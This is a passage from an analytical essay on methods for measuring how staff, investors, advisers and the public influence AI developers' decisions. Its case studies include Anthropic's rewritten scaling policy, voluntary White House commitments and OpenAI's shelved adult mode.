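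Enns has since made a more technical criticism, which matters for anyone who wants to study disagreements. In earlier work, Gilens had tried to get around the similarity of preferences by keeping only policies on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, argues that this created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when someone combines the parts. These invented figures show how it can happen:

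| Policies | Affluent support | Low-income support | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent are keener | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The affluent are keener | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| The affluent are less keen | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| The affluent are less keen | 50% | 70% | 30% |

As low-income support rises, adoption rises from 30 to 40 per cent among policies the affluent like more, and from 20 to 30 per cent among those they like less. But across all four rows, adoption averages 30 per cent at every level of low-income support, so poorer people's views appear to make no difference, while affluent support still predicts adoption.

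The paradox doesn't prove that officials listened to poorer people, because adoption in this table depends only on affluent support. Officials who ignored everyone else would produce the same figures. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot show whether policy responds more to one income group than to another, but he finds that policy tracks the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that Enns's results were rather close to Gilens's, since proposals were more likely to become law when the affluent liked them more than others did. Enns answered that, if this was an advantage, it worked through a completely different mechanism.

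Given Enns's result, a researcher who studies AI developers should report results for all launches as well as for those on which staff and investors disagreed. She should also check whether the pattern within each kind of disagreement still holds when she combines them.

### Why a few dozen decisions are not enough

Correlated preferences do not bias a regression, but they make its estimates less precise. When two predictors have a correlation of r, the standard error of each coefficient, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, grows by a factor of

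1/√(1 − r²)

With r = 0.78, this is 1/√(1 − 0.61), or about 1.6, so a researcher would need about 2.6 times as many decisions to recover the lost precision.

The correlation between the two groups' preferences made Gilens and Page's standard errors about 1.6 times larger, but this mattered little because, with 1,779 policies, they were still only 0.08. A study of AI developers might have 40 decisions. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so, all else equal, 40 decisions would give a standard error of about 0.53. Even a coefficient as large as the one for affluent citizens, 0.76, would then have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.8, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the group had any influence. If the two groups' preferences were uncorrelated, the standard error would be about 0.33 and the same coefficient would be distinguishable from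 zero.

Splitting each launch into several issues adds less information than the number of extra rows suggests. Bashir points out that Gilens and Page's data contain at least nine survey questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Each counts as a separate victory for the wealthy, though there was only one agreement. Five questions about one model launch would raise the same problem, since the same managers probably settled them together under the same pressures.

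### When OpenAI asked the public

The closest match to this design at an AI developer concerns how models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English.

Participants ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

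This 80 per cent measures preference attainment, not influence, because OpenAI wrote the rules before it asked these people. The figure may also overstate the agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. And if the figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time.

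The changes that followed are better evidence because the existing Spec provides a clear baseline. To turn the disagreements into proposals, OpenAI used a model to look for patterns and test possible amendments, while a researcher read the responses and drafted others. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

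Some of the adopted changes might have happened without public input, because reviewers considered participants' views alongside product changes that were already under way. Reviewers also refused some proposals. They asked, for instance, whether looser rules could allow mass manipulation, a risk that someone ranking single answers would have no reason to consider. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least chance of changing the rules that constrain the models most. OpenAI also chose the prompts and decided which proposals to accept.

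Anthropic had run a comparable exercise in 2023, Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic used the results to train an experimental model, so the exercise was mainly research into what the public would choose. OpenAI treats public input as a continuing project, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a feedback mechanism the company is investing in. Neither company's exercise asked people whether or when to release a model, or compared the public's wishes with those of staff, investors or regulators.

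### A coding scheme for AI developers

No public data set appears to record how AI developers' decisions compare with the positions of several groups. Building one would be feasible, but a useful one would need strict rules about what counts as a position.

| What to record | Rule | Fault it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | One question with one scale, such as launch date, who gets access, or safeguards against cyberattacks | Mixed outcomes that nobody can score |
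| How it entered the data | Take every release by the chosen developers, plus a random sample of demands from petitions, surveys, shareholder resolutions and regulators' letters | Missing non-decisions |
| Positions | Use only dated statements from before the decision; leave unknown positions blank | Guesswork and hindsight |
| Likely preference | Record separately, with evidence such as what the group later accepted | Tactical positions |
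| Starting points | Record the last documented plan, an earlier plan if there is one, and what would happen by default | Results that depend on one baseline |
| Importance | Rate each issue for each group from 1 to 3; publish scores with and without weights | Unequal importance of issues |
| Other causes | Note test results, rivals' launches, legal duties, shortages of computing power and managers' stated views | Credit for coincidence |

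In a study of AI developers, the sample of demands plays the role that survey questions played for Gilens and Page. If petitioners ask a company to let outside experts test every model before launch and the company never responds, the coder still includes the demand and records after a fixed period, say a year, that nothing changed. The sample would still miss ideas that nobody dared to raise. Two people should code each row independently and publish how often they agreed. Staff should also be split into several groups.

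The column for each group's position would be the hardest to fill. For GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, the plan (an October release) and the outcome are easy to code. But no one has reported that the officials and researchers who had called for stronger oversight asked OpenAI to hold back this particular model. Saachi Jain's remark that the model had not met the bar explained the decision, so a coder couldn't count it as a position that staff had taken beforehand. The investors' preferences are not public. If a researcher filled these gaps by assuming that investors want launches and safety staff want delays, her results would largely reflect those assumptions.

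## What do kept and broken commitments reveal?

A developer's own promises are easier to code than other groups' positions because the developer has usually published them with a date. Comparing these promises with the developer's later decisions shows how much it was willing to give up to keep them.

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference: they work out what people prefer from what they choose among alternatives they know about. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 to study consumers. Applied to promises, the idea is that a developer keeps one if

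v + r > c,

where v is how much its managers value what the promise protects, r is what breaking it would cost the company in lost staff, angry officials or fines, and c is the cost of keeping it.

Suppose a developer has promised to let outsiders test every model. If a test costs $1 million and the developer pays for it, we learn only that v + r exceeds $1 million, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions. We learn much more if it delays a launch to finish the test and loses $500 million. We learn more from a broken promise when keeping it would have cost less. A developer that skips the $1 million test puts almost no value on it, but one that refuses to lose $500 million might still care a good deal about safety.

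But a kept promise doesn't separate v from r. Managers might delay a launch because they worry about the public, or because their researchers would otherwise resign, in which case the delay reflects the researchers' preferences. The inference also fails if nobody can tell what the promise meant, if the developer was unable to keep it, or if the developer would have done the same thing without promising.

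### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

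The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. Scores varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 35% |
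| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir zero for weight security in one place and full marks in another. The top score overstates how well the companies did, since half of them made no audio or image models and got full marks for that reason. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. This promise was easy to keep, because companies want customers to know what their products can do.

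A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its commitment, though the company may still have kept it. At least ten companies scored zero on weight security, but a company could guard its weights well and say nothing, partly because details might help thieves. With public reporting, however, the companies promised to publish, so a missing report comes close to a breach. For example, OpenAI got no credit for reporting its flagship model's limitations or appropriate uses. Even then, the commitments covered only models more powerful than earlier ones, and a company might argue that its flagship fell outside them.

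High scores are also hard to interpret. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Public documents also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

### How much the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues measured how much developers promise in their safety frameworks. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent and gave equal weight to four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The median developer scored 18 per cent. A developer that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54 per cent, and much of the shortfall therefore seems to be a matter of choice.

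Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

Among companies scored only in the White House study, IBM got 53 per cent, Salesforce 50, and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 37 each. That study gives inconsistent totals for Palantir and Scale AI. Among companies scored only in the framework study, the Emirati company G42 got 24 per cent, xAI 16, Magic 11 and Naver 10. SaferAI, which produced the framework study, discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

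The frameworks were weakest on three points, and a developer that promised nothing on these points cannot have broken a commitment about them. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues report one fairly clear breach. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish these results. A model card costs little compared with training a model, so its absence is better evidence of xAI's priorities than a low score is. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack capabilities in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the next month, omitted those thresholds.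 xAI may have removed them because Grok 4 exceeded them, or because it decided they were badly chosen.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required a stricter level once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. The policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Later versions kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

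Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and on the industry-wide measures it concedes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment as needed in two situations, both of which concern models able to squeeze two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one:

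- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it keeps a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic must then at least match their protections.

This leaves out the situation that worries people most, in which a careless rival is close behind or ahead. Anthropic may still pause in that case, but it doesn't promise to.

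Its main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others press on, the least careful set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that they were safe but didn't show that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory trials gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
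- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not taking over the job as Anthropic had hoped.
- One company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of weight security in its scheme as "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

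Critics thought Anthropic was choosing speed. Semafor gave that reading in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and quoted an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the rewrite among the decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was, along with its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research.

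Anthropic replied in April 2026 by amending the policy to state that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which it said had also been true under version 3.0. The amendment makes clear that the policy allows a pause, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to one. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of choices that had involved some sacrifice by the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, they included strict filters on biological questions, the delay of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei granted that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Thezvi accepts that the choices were expensive but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

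Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it withdrew the promise before having to act on it there. It had kept the promise at the previous level, applying stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it called "reasonable costs". Anthropic therefore kept the pledge while the burden was manageable and withdrew it when it expected the burden to grow. The inequality above allows two explanations, both of which lead to the same decision. Critics think c had grown, because a pause would mean losing revenue and position. Anthropic argues that v had shrunk, because a pause that rivals ignore protects nobody.

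Anthropic's record under the new policy will be harder to interpret. In October 2026 it met one of its published goals nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its filters against biological weapons. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company had picked a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and that it judged the result itself. A developer that promises only what it expects to achieve will break fewer promises even if its priorities stay the same. The thresholds also keep changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a researcher should check each model against the old thresholds as well.

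### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's earlier pledge was less absolute than the headlines suggested. Stelling and colleagues point out that under Version 2.2, if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own models would add little to the danger.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2026 policy because OpenAI's requirements stand until a rival releases such a system,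 whereas Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if the competitive situation is favourable.

Google DeepMind added a similar clause in the third version of its framework, letting it consider how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' models. Such clauses could let standards fall across the industry, since each developer's standard partly depends on the others', but a fixed standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage. The clauses also complicate the study of broken promises, because a developer that has reserved the right to lower its safeguards breaks no promise when it does so. OpenAI, at least, has to announce any adjustment, so outsiders could see it use the clause.

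### Did investors or competitors win?

It is tempting to infer from Anthropic's rewrite that investors or competition won. These are different claims. Investors influenced the rewrite if Anthropic would have kept the pledge had they wanted it to. Competitors can affect the decision without wanting anything from Anthropic's policy, simply by making a pause more expensive or less useful. The change of text is compatible with both claims and with several others:

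| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors wanted the pledge gone | Requests from investors before the rewrite; drafts that mention fundraising | Investors valued the pledge, or learned of the change afterwards |
| Managers feared falling behind | Internal estimates of what a pause would cost; a new pledge once rivals accept the same limits | Managers planned the same change when they expected a long lead |
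| New evidence about risk | Test results that led staff to distrust the thresholds before anyone proposed a rewrite | Staff trusted the tests as much as before |
| The rule was unworkable | Engineers' estimates that no company could build the safeguards alone | Estimates that Anthropic could build them at a high price |
| Staff advised it | Safety staff drafted the change or argued for it | Safety staff objected and managers overruled them |
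| Government pressure | Requests from officials; contract terms that conflict with a pause | Officials showed no interest in the pledge |

The published policy already helps us assess some of these explanations. If ambiguous tests had been the only problem, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and allowed a wider margin for error, as it did in 2025 when it applied stricter safeguards without being sure its models needed them. If the safeguards were impossible, promising to delay when Anthropic is in the lead would be odd, though a lead would at least give it time to work on them. Both remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing, so worry about competitors probably did matter, as Anthropic says. But that worry was about the future, because the policy states that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

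The case that investors influenced the decision is much weaker. Anthropic doesn't mention them in its explanation, but it might have left them out whether or not they had a say. Drafts and comments from before February 2026 would help most in settling this, especially any that show who first proposed dropping the pledge and what the alternatives were.

A later decision also counts against the idea that Anthropic had simply put speed first. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026),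 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in general releases, which a coder would have to record as a different decision.

If no rule required the delay, it is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than keeping an easy promise would be. That isn't certain, because Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic had activated part of its policy earlier that month but doesn't identify which part. The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems, since OpenAI had halted some of its own training in September. Investors may not have opposed it either. Anthropic had recently listed on the stock market, and its shares were up 8 per cent after the announcement, according to the Financial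 Times figures in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Other news may have moved the price, but there was no obvious sign that shareholders punished the company for slowing down.

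## How can a single decision be reconstructed?

Process tracing examines one decision at a time. Researchers can use it to study why Amodei chose to delay the next model, which they can't learn from the rise in Anthropic's share price. They list rival explanations, work out what evidence each would have left if it were true, and then look for that evidence. In 2008, Dür described process tracing as the most common way of studying interest groups' influence in the EU.

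The usual evidence covers what a group wanted, what it did to get it, whom it could reach, how decision-makers responded, and whether the group was satisfied afterwards. One of Dür's examples is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study, which argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of company heads, helped get the Single European Act passed, the treaty that prepared the way for the EU's single market. The Round Table had access to key politicians, its ideas appeared in their decisions, and its campaign coincided with the revival of European integration in the mid-1980s. This evidence is good reason to suspect influence, but we might find all of it even if governments had already wanted a single market and merely welcomed industry's support.

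The researcher also has to decide beforehand what counts as influence. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that prevented a European compensation fund for oil spills and got decisions moved to the international level. The case study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had influenced only technical questions. Dür disagrees, since the forum had achieved its aims. For a cancelled product, the researcher can count a group's objection as decisive if the company would otherwise have kept its plan to launch.

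### What different kinds of evidence can show

In political science, a hoop test looks for evidence without which an explanation cannot be true. Suppose a manager cancels a launch and we suspect that staff objections were decisive. She must then have known about the objections or expected them. If she cancelled before anyone objected and had no reason to expect objections, we can reject the explanation. If she did know about them, that is only weak support for the explanation, because managers ignore many of the objections they hear.

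Evidence is sufficient for an explanation if it could exist only when the explanation is true. A smoking gun comes close, such as a candid message the manager sent before the decision saying that she would launch tomorrow if the safety team withdrew its objection. Not finding such a message is only weak evidence against the explanation, because few managers write them.

Most evidence only shifts the odds. Perhaps the manager cancelled the launch two days after staff sent her a petition. That is more likely if the objections were decisive, but it could also be a coincidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Write S for "staff objections were decisive" and E for the evidence:

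P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)]

P(S) is the prior, the probability we gave the explanation before seeing the evidence, and P(S | E) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. Suppose the prior is 0.5, and that we would expect such timing with probability 0.6 if the objections were decisive and 0.3 if they were not. Then

P(S | E) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67.

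The evidence doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1. Someone who started with a prior of 0.2 would reach only 0.33, so two careful people can look at the same petition and still disagree. In any real case, the numbers are guesses. The formula is useful mainly because it forces the researcher to ask how likely the evidence would be if her favourite explanation were false.

The rule also helps researchers interpret missing evidence. Dür warns that researchers who find a gap in the causal chain may conclude that a group had no influence, when they merely lack sources. Suppose a decisive phone call from an investor would become public one time in ten. If we find no trace of a call, the probability that the investor was decisive falls only from a prior of 0.5 to 0.47. If such calls always became public, finding no trace would rule out the possibility that one was decisive.

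Another mistake is to count repeated reports as independent evidence. Three independent pieces of evidence as strong as the petition's timing would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.89. If three newspapers repeat the same interview, they provide only one piece of evidence, which would raise the probability to 0.67 if it were that strong.

### OpenAI's "adult mode"

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. OpenAI shelved the feature five months later. The press covered the dispute unusually well, but the reports collected here don't identify who made the final decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't identify that person or group either, because it covers only catastrophic risks.

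Much of the history comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which appeared in India as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. With later reports, it gives this sequence:

- **2021:** OpenAI finds that AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on its models, sometimes steers players into violent sexual scenes. Late that year it bans erotic content.
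- **2024:** Some employees and executives suggest pornographic products. Others object that OpenAI is already struggling to protect users' mental health, and the ideas go nowhere.
- **October 2025:** Altman announces the feature for December, saying that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". The businessman Mark Cuban doubts that the company can keep children out, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune.
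- **January 2026:** The launch has slipped to the first quarter. OpenAI's council of outside advisers on well-being, which includes experts in psychology and neuroscience, unanimously opposes the plan. OpenAI goes ahead anyway.
- **Early March:** OpenAI postpones the launch again but says it still intends to release the feature.
- **Later in March:** The Journal publishes the advisers' warnings. OpenAI then closes Sora, its video app, and within days the Financial Times reports that it has shelved adult mode indefinitely.

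There are at least five explanations for the last step. The table shows what we should expect to find if each was decisive.

| Explanation | What we should expect to find |
|---|---|
| Staff objections and a resignation | Internal pressure that grew before the decision, or managers responding to the resignation |
| Investors' concern | Objections from investors before the decision, followed by a change of plan |
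| The advisers' opposition | A change of plan after the advisers objected |
| An unreliable age check | A promise to launch once the check improved |
| A wider retreat from side products | Cuts at the same time to products that had nothing to do with sex |

The advisers' opposition in January was not enough by itself to make OpenAI drop the feature. Council members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access to it. According to people familiar with the meeting, one member said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". In early March the company was still planning a launch. The advisers may have had more influence later. When OpenAI shelved the feature, it said it wanted long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment, which was close to the advisers' main worry. By then the Journal's article had also made their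 warning public, which made it more embarrassing to ignore. Or OpenAI may have shelved the feature for other reasons and cited the need for research because it was the most respectable explanation.

Staff had resisted similar ideas in 2024, apparently successfully. This time they identified risks such as compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and damage to users' offline relationships, according to documents the Journal reviewed. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) reports that a senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". We don't know when he left, so we can't tell whether managers were reacting to his departure. But some staff worried that a ban on erotica rested on the same reasoning that people had once used to ban LGBT topics.

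In January, before the decision, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, who had also spoken out against adult mode. The company says it acted on a complaint of sex discrimination and not because of her views, and she denies the allegation (Thubron, 2026, *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*). Management therefore had one fewer senior critic of the feature when it gave up the launch. That counts a little against the idea that opposition at the top had been growing, though other managers may have changed their minds.

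The evidence about investors comes from two unnamed people, who told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). This contradicted Altman's suggestion that explicit content would bring growth and extra revenue. Investors also had new reasons to worry, because users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made fake nude images of real people, including children, and OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths. We lack a record of when the investors spoke, to whom, and whether plans changed afterwards.

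The age check had a serious fault. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that it had at one point taken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so an error rate that high could have given up to 12 million of them access. The Financial Times put the error rate above 10 per cent. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be foolproof. (The Next Web describes the error as affecting one user in ten, which is a different measure, because most users are adults.)

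If the age check's errors had been decisive, we would expect OpenAI to tie the launch to a lower error rate. Instead it asked for research into emotional attachment, which even a perfect age check would not provide. The same argument applies to the engineers' other problem, which was that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Such faults would justify another postponement, and the Journal's sources cited technical difficulties as one reason for the delay in early March. But these faults explain an indefinite hold less well, unless the engineers had concluded that they couldn't fix them.

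The prediction about a wider retreat came true. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that in the same few days, OpenAI closed Sora and scaled back Instant Checkout, its shopping feature. The retreat also fits OpenAI's earlier explanation. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reports that in early March a spokesperson said the delay was needed so that OpenAI could first work on more important things, such as the model's intelligence and personalisation. Gus Hurwitz, a technology scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios he would look at the shelving first as "simply a pure business decision".

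Investors may still have influenced the retreat. They reportedly preferred a "super app" for business that combined ChatGPT with OpenAI's coding tools. If managers cut side products to please them, investors influenced the decision even without mentioning erotica. According to Axios, OpenAI appeared to be preparing to sell shares to the public, and Hurwitz added that this was a bad time to "spook potential investors". If so, managers may have been anticipating how people who did not yet own shares would react. Or they may have wanted to catch up with Anthropic among business customers, whatever investors thought.

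### How good is the evidence?

OpenAI has said little on the record. A spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times that the feature was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). The company also said it lacked "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and wanted to concentrate on its core products. OpenAI told TechCrunch it had "nothing further to add", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026).

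The evidence about investors and training problems comes mainly from people who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times. Many outlets then repeated its story, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. They also differ on how much the objections influenced the decision. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and internal resistance were "decisive", while The Next Web says that investors' objection may have been decisive. Sriram, summarising the same story for Reuters, reports only that employees and investors had raised concerns.

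Dür's warnings about interviews apply here. Lobbyists tend to exaggerate their influence, while decision-makers insist that nobody influenced them. People also have unreliable memories and tend to turn unconnected events into a story. Researchers make this worse by interviewing whoever is easiest to reach, which in Brussels usually means Commission officials. For an AI developer, the easiest people to reach may be former employees who left after a dispute. They can be honest and well informed about the objections but still not know what persuaded the chief executive.

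The retreat probably best explains the timing, since it is the only one of the five explanations supported by both OpenAI's statements and its other actions that week. It explains less well why OpenAI gave up on any launch date, because a busy company could have postponed the feature a third time. The objections and the legal risk probably contributed to that decision. The published evidence does not show which group's objection mattered most, or whether one alone would have been enough.

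The hold appears to have lasted until at least 6 September 2026, when ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and the feature had no launch date, according to the Brazilian report *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). The legal risk grew in October, when the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI may still revive the feature, but the length of the hold makes it unlikely that the March announcement was just another short delay.

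### When removing one group changes nothing

Even with a complete set of internal messages, we might not be able to tell which objection stopped a feature, because there may have been more objections than were needed to stop it. Suppose that staff, investors and advisers all object, and that managers will drop a feature if any two of the three groups do. Withdrawing any one group's objection would not change the decision, so each group appears to have had no influence, although the feature would have launched if none of them had objected.

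The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, offers one way to share out the credit. Imagine the groups joining the opposition one at a time, and note whose arrival stops the feature. Then average over all the possible orders:

| Order of joining | Group that tips the decision |
|---|---|
| Staff, investors, advisers | Investors |
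| Staff, advisers, investors | Advisers |
| Investors, staff, advisers | Staff |
| Investors, advisers, staff | Advisers |
| Advisers, staff, investors | Staff |
| Advisers, investors, staff | Investors |

Each group tips the decision in two of the six orders, so each gets one third.

The two answers are useful for different purposes. If an advocate of the feature wants to know whether winning over the staff alone would have saved it, the answer is no, because she would have had to win over two groups. One third would mislead her. But if a historian wants to divide responsibility for the outcome, equal shares make sense, because three zeros would leave no group responsible. The Shapley value also helps judge how much a group's support is worth before anyone knows which other groups will object.

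The shares depend on the rule. If managers stop a feature only when investors and at least one other group object, investors tip the decision in four of the six orders, so they get two thirds, and staff and advisers get one sixth each. Investors are now the only group whose removal would change the outcome.

The rule that any two groups are enough to stop a release does not fit the record on adult mode very well. By January the advisers were unanimously opposed and some staff were objecting, yet OpenAI went ahead. Either those objections grew stronger by late March, or the decision needed something else, such as investors' concern or the wider retreat. A researcher who assigned each group one third of the credit would be assuming the rule she needed to discover.

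The Shapley value also ignores the actual order of objections, which process tracing may reveal. If investors complained last and managers gave in the next day, the investors tipped the decision. But it would be odd to give them sole credit, since their complaint worked only because somebody else had already objected.

### Asking people who had influence

The outlets that called investors' criticism decisive were judging influence, and researchers can collect such judgments systematically. To measure attributed influence, they ask groups to rate themselves or one another, or they ask outside experts. This takes much less work than process tracing. It can also cover every channel at once, because someone rating an investor's influence can consider both private calls and the fear that the investor will sell.

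*Who Matters to CEOs?* (Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld, 1999) surveyed the chief executives of 80 large American companies. The executives rated shareholders, employees, customers, government and communities on their power, the legitimacy and urgency of their claims, and the priority they received from management. Groups with more power, legitimacy and urgency received more priority, but the study found no link between these priorities and a company's financial performance.

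These results support the idea that managers respond to more than power alone. But the same executive supplied both sets of ratings, and one who had just described employees' claims as urgent and legitimate might not want to admit that he ignored them. Priority, like access, is also different from influence over a decision.

People can have reasons to rate influence inaccurately. Dür notes that an association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against it. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the NGOs. Experts have less at stake, but a few famous cases may shape their judgment, or they may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. A survey of AI experts taken just after the adult mode story would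 probably have produced high ratings for investors, whatever had happened inside OpenAI.

Ratings can also give the opposite result from a comparison of preferences with outcomes. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compared three measures of an organisation's influence: its own rating, its reputation among others, and preference attainment. The data came from a survey of 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy and their submissions to government consultations. The distribution of influence varied substantially between the measures. Self-ratings and reputations showed signs of a common pattern, while preference attainment seemed to measure something else.

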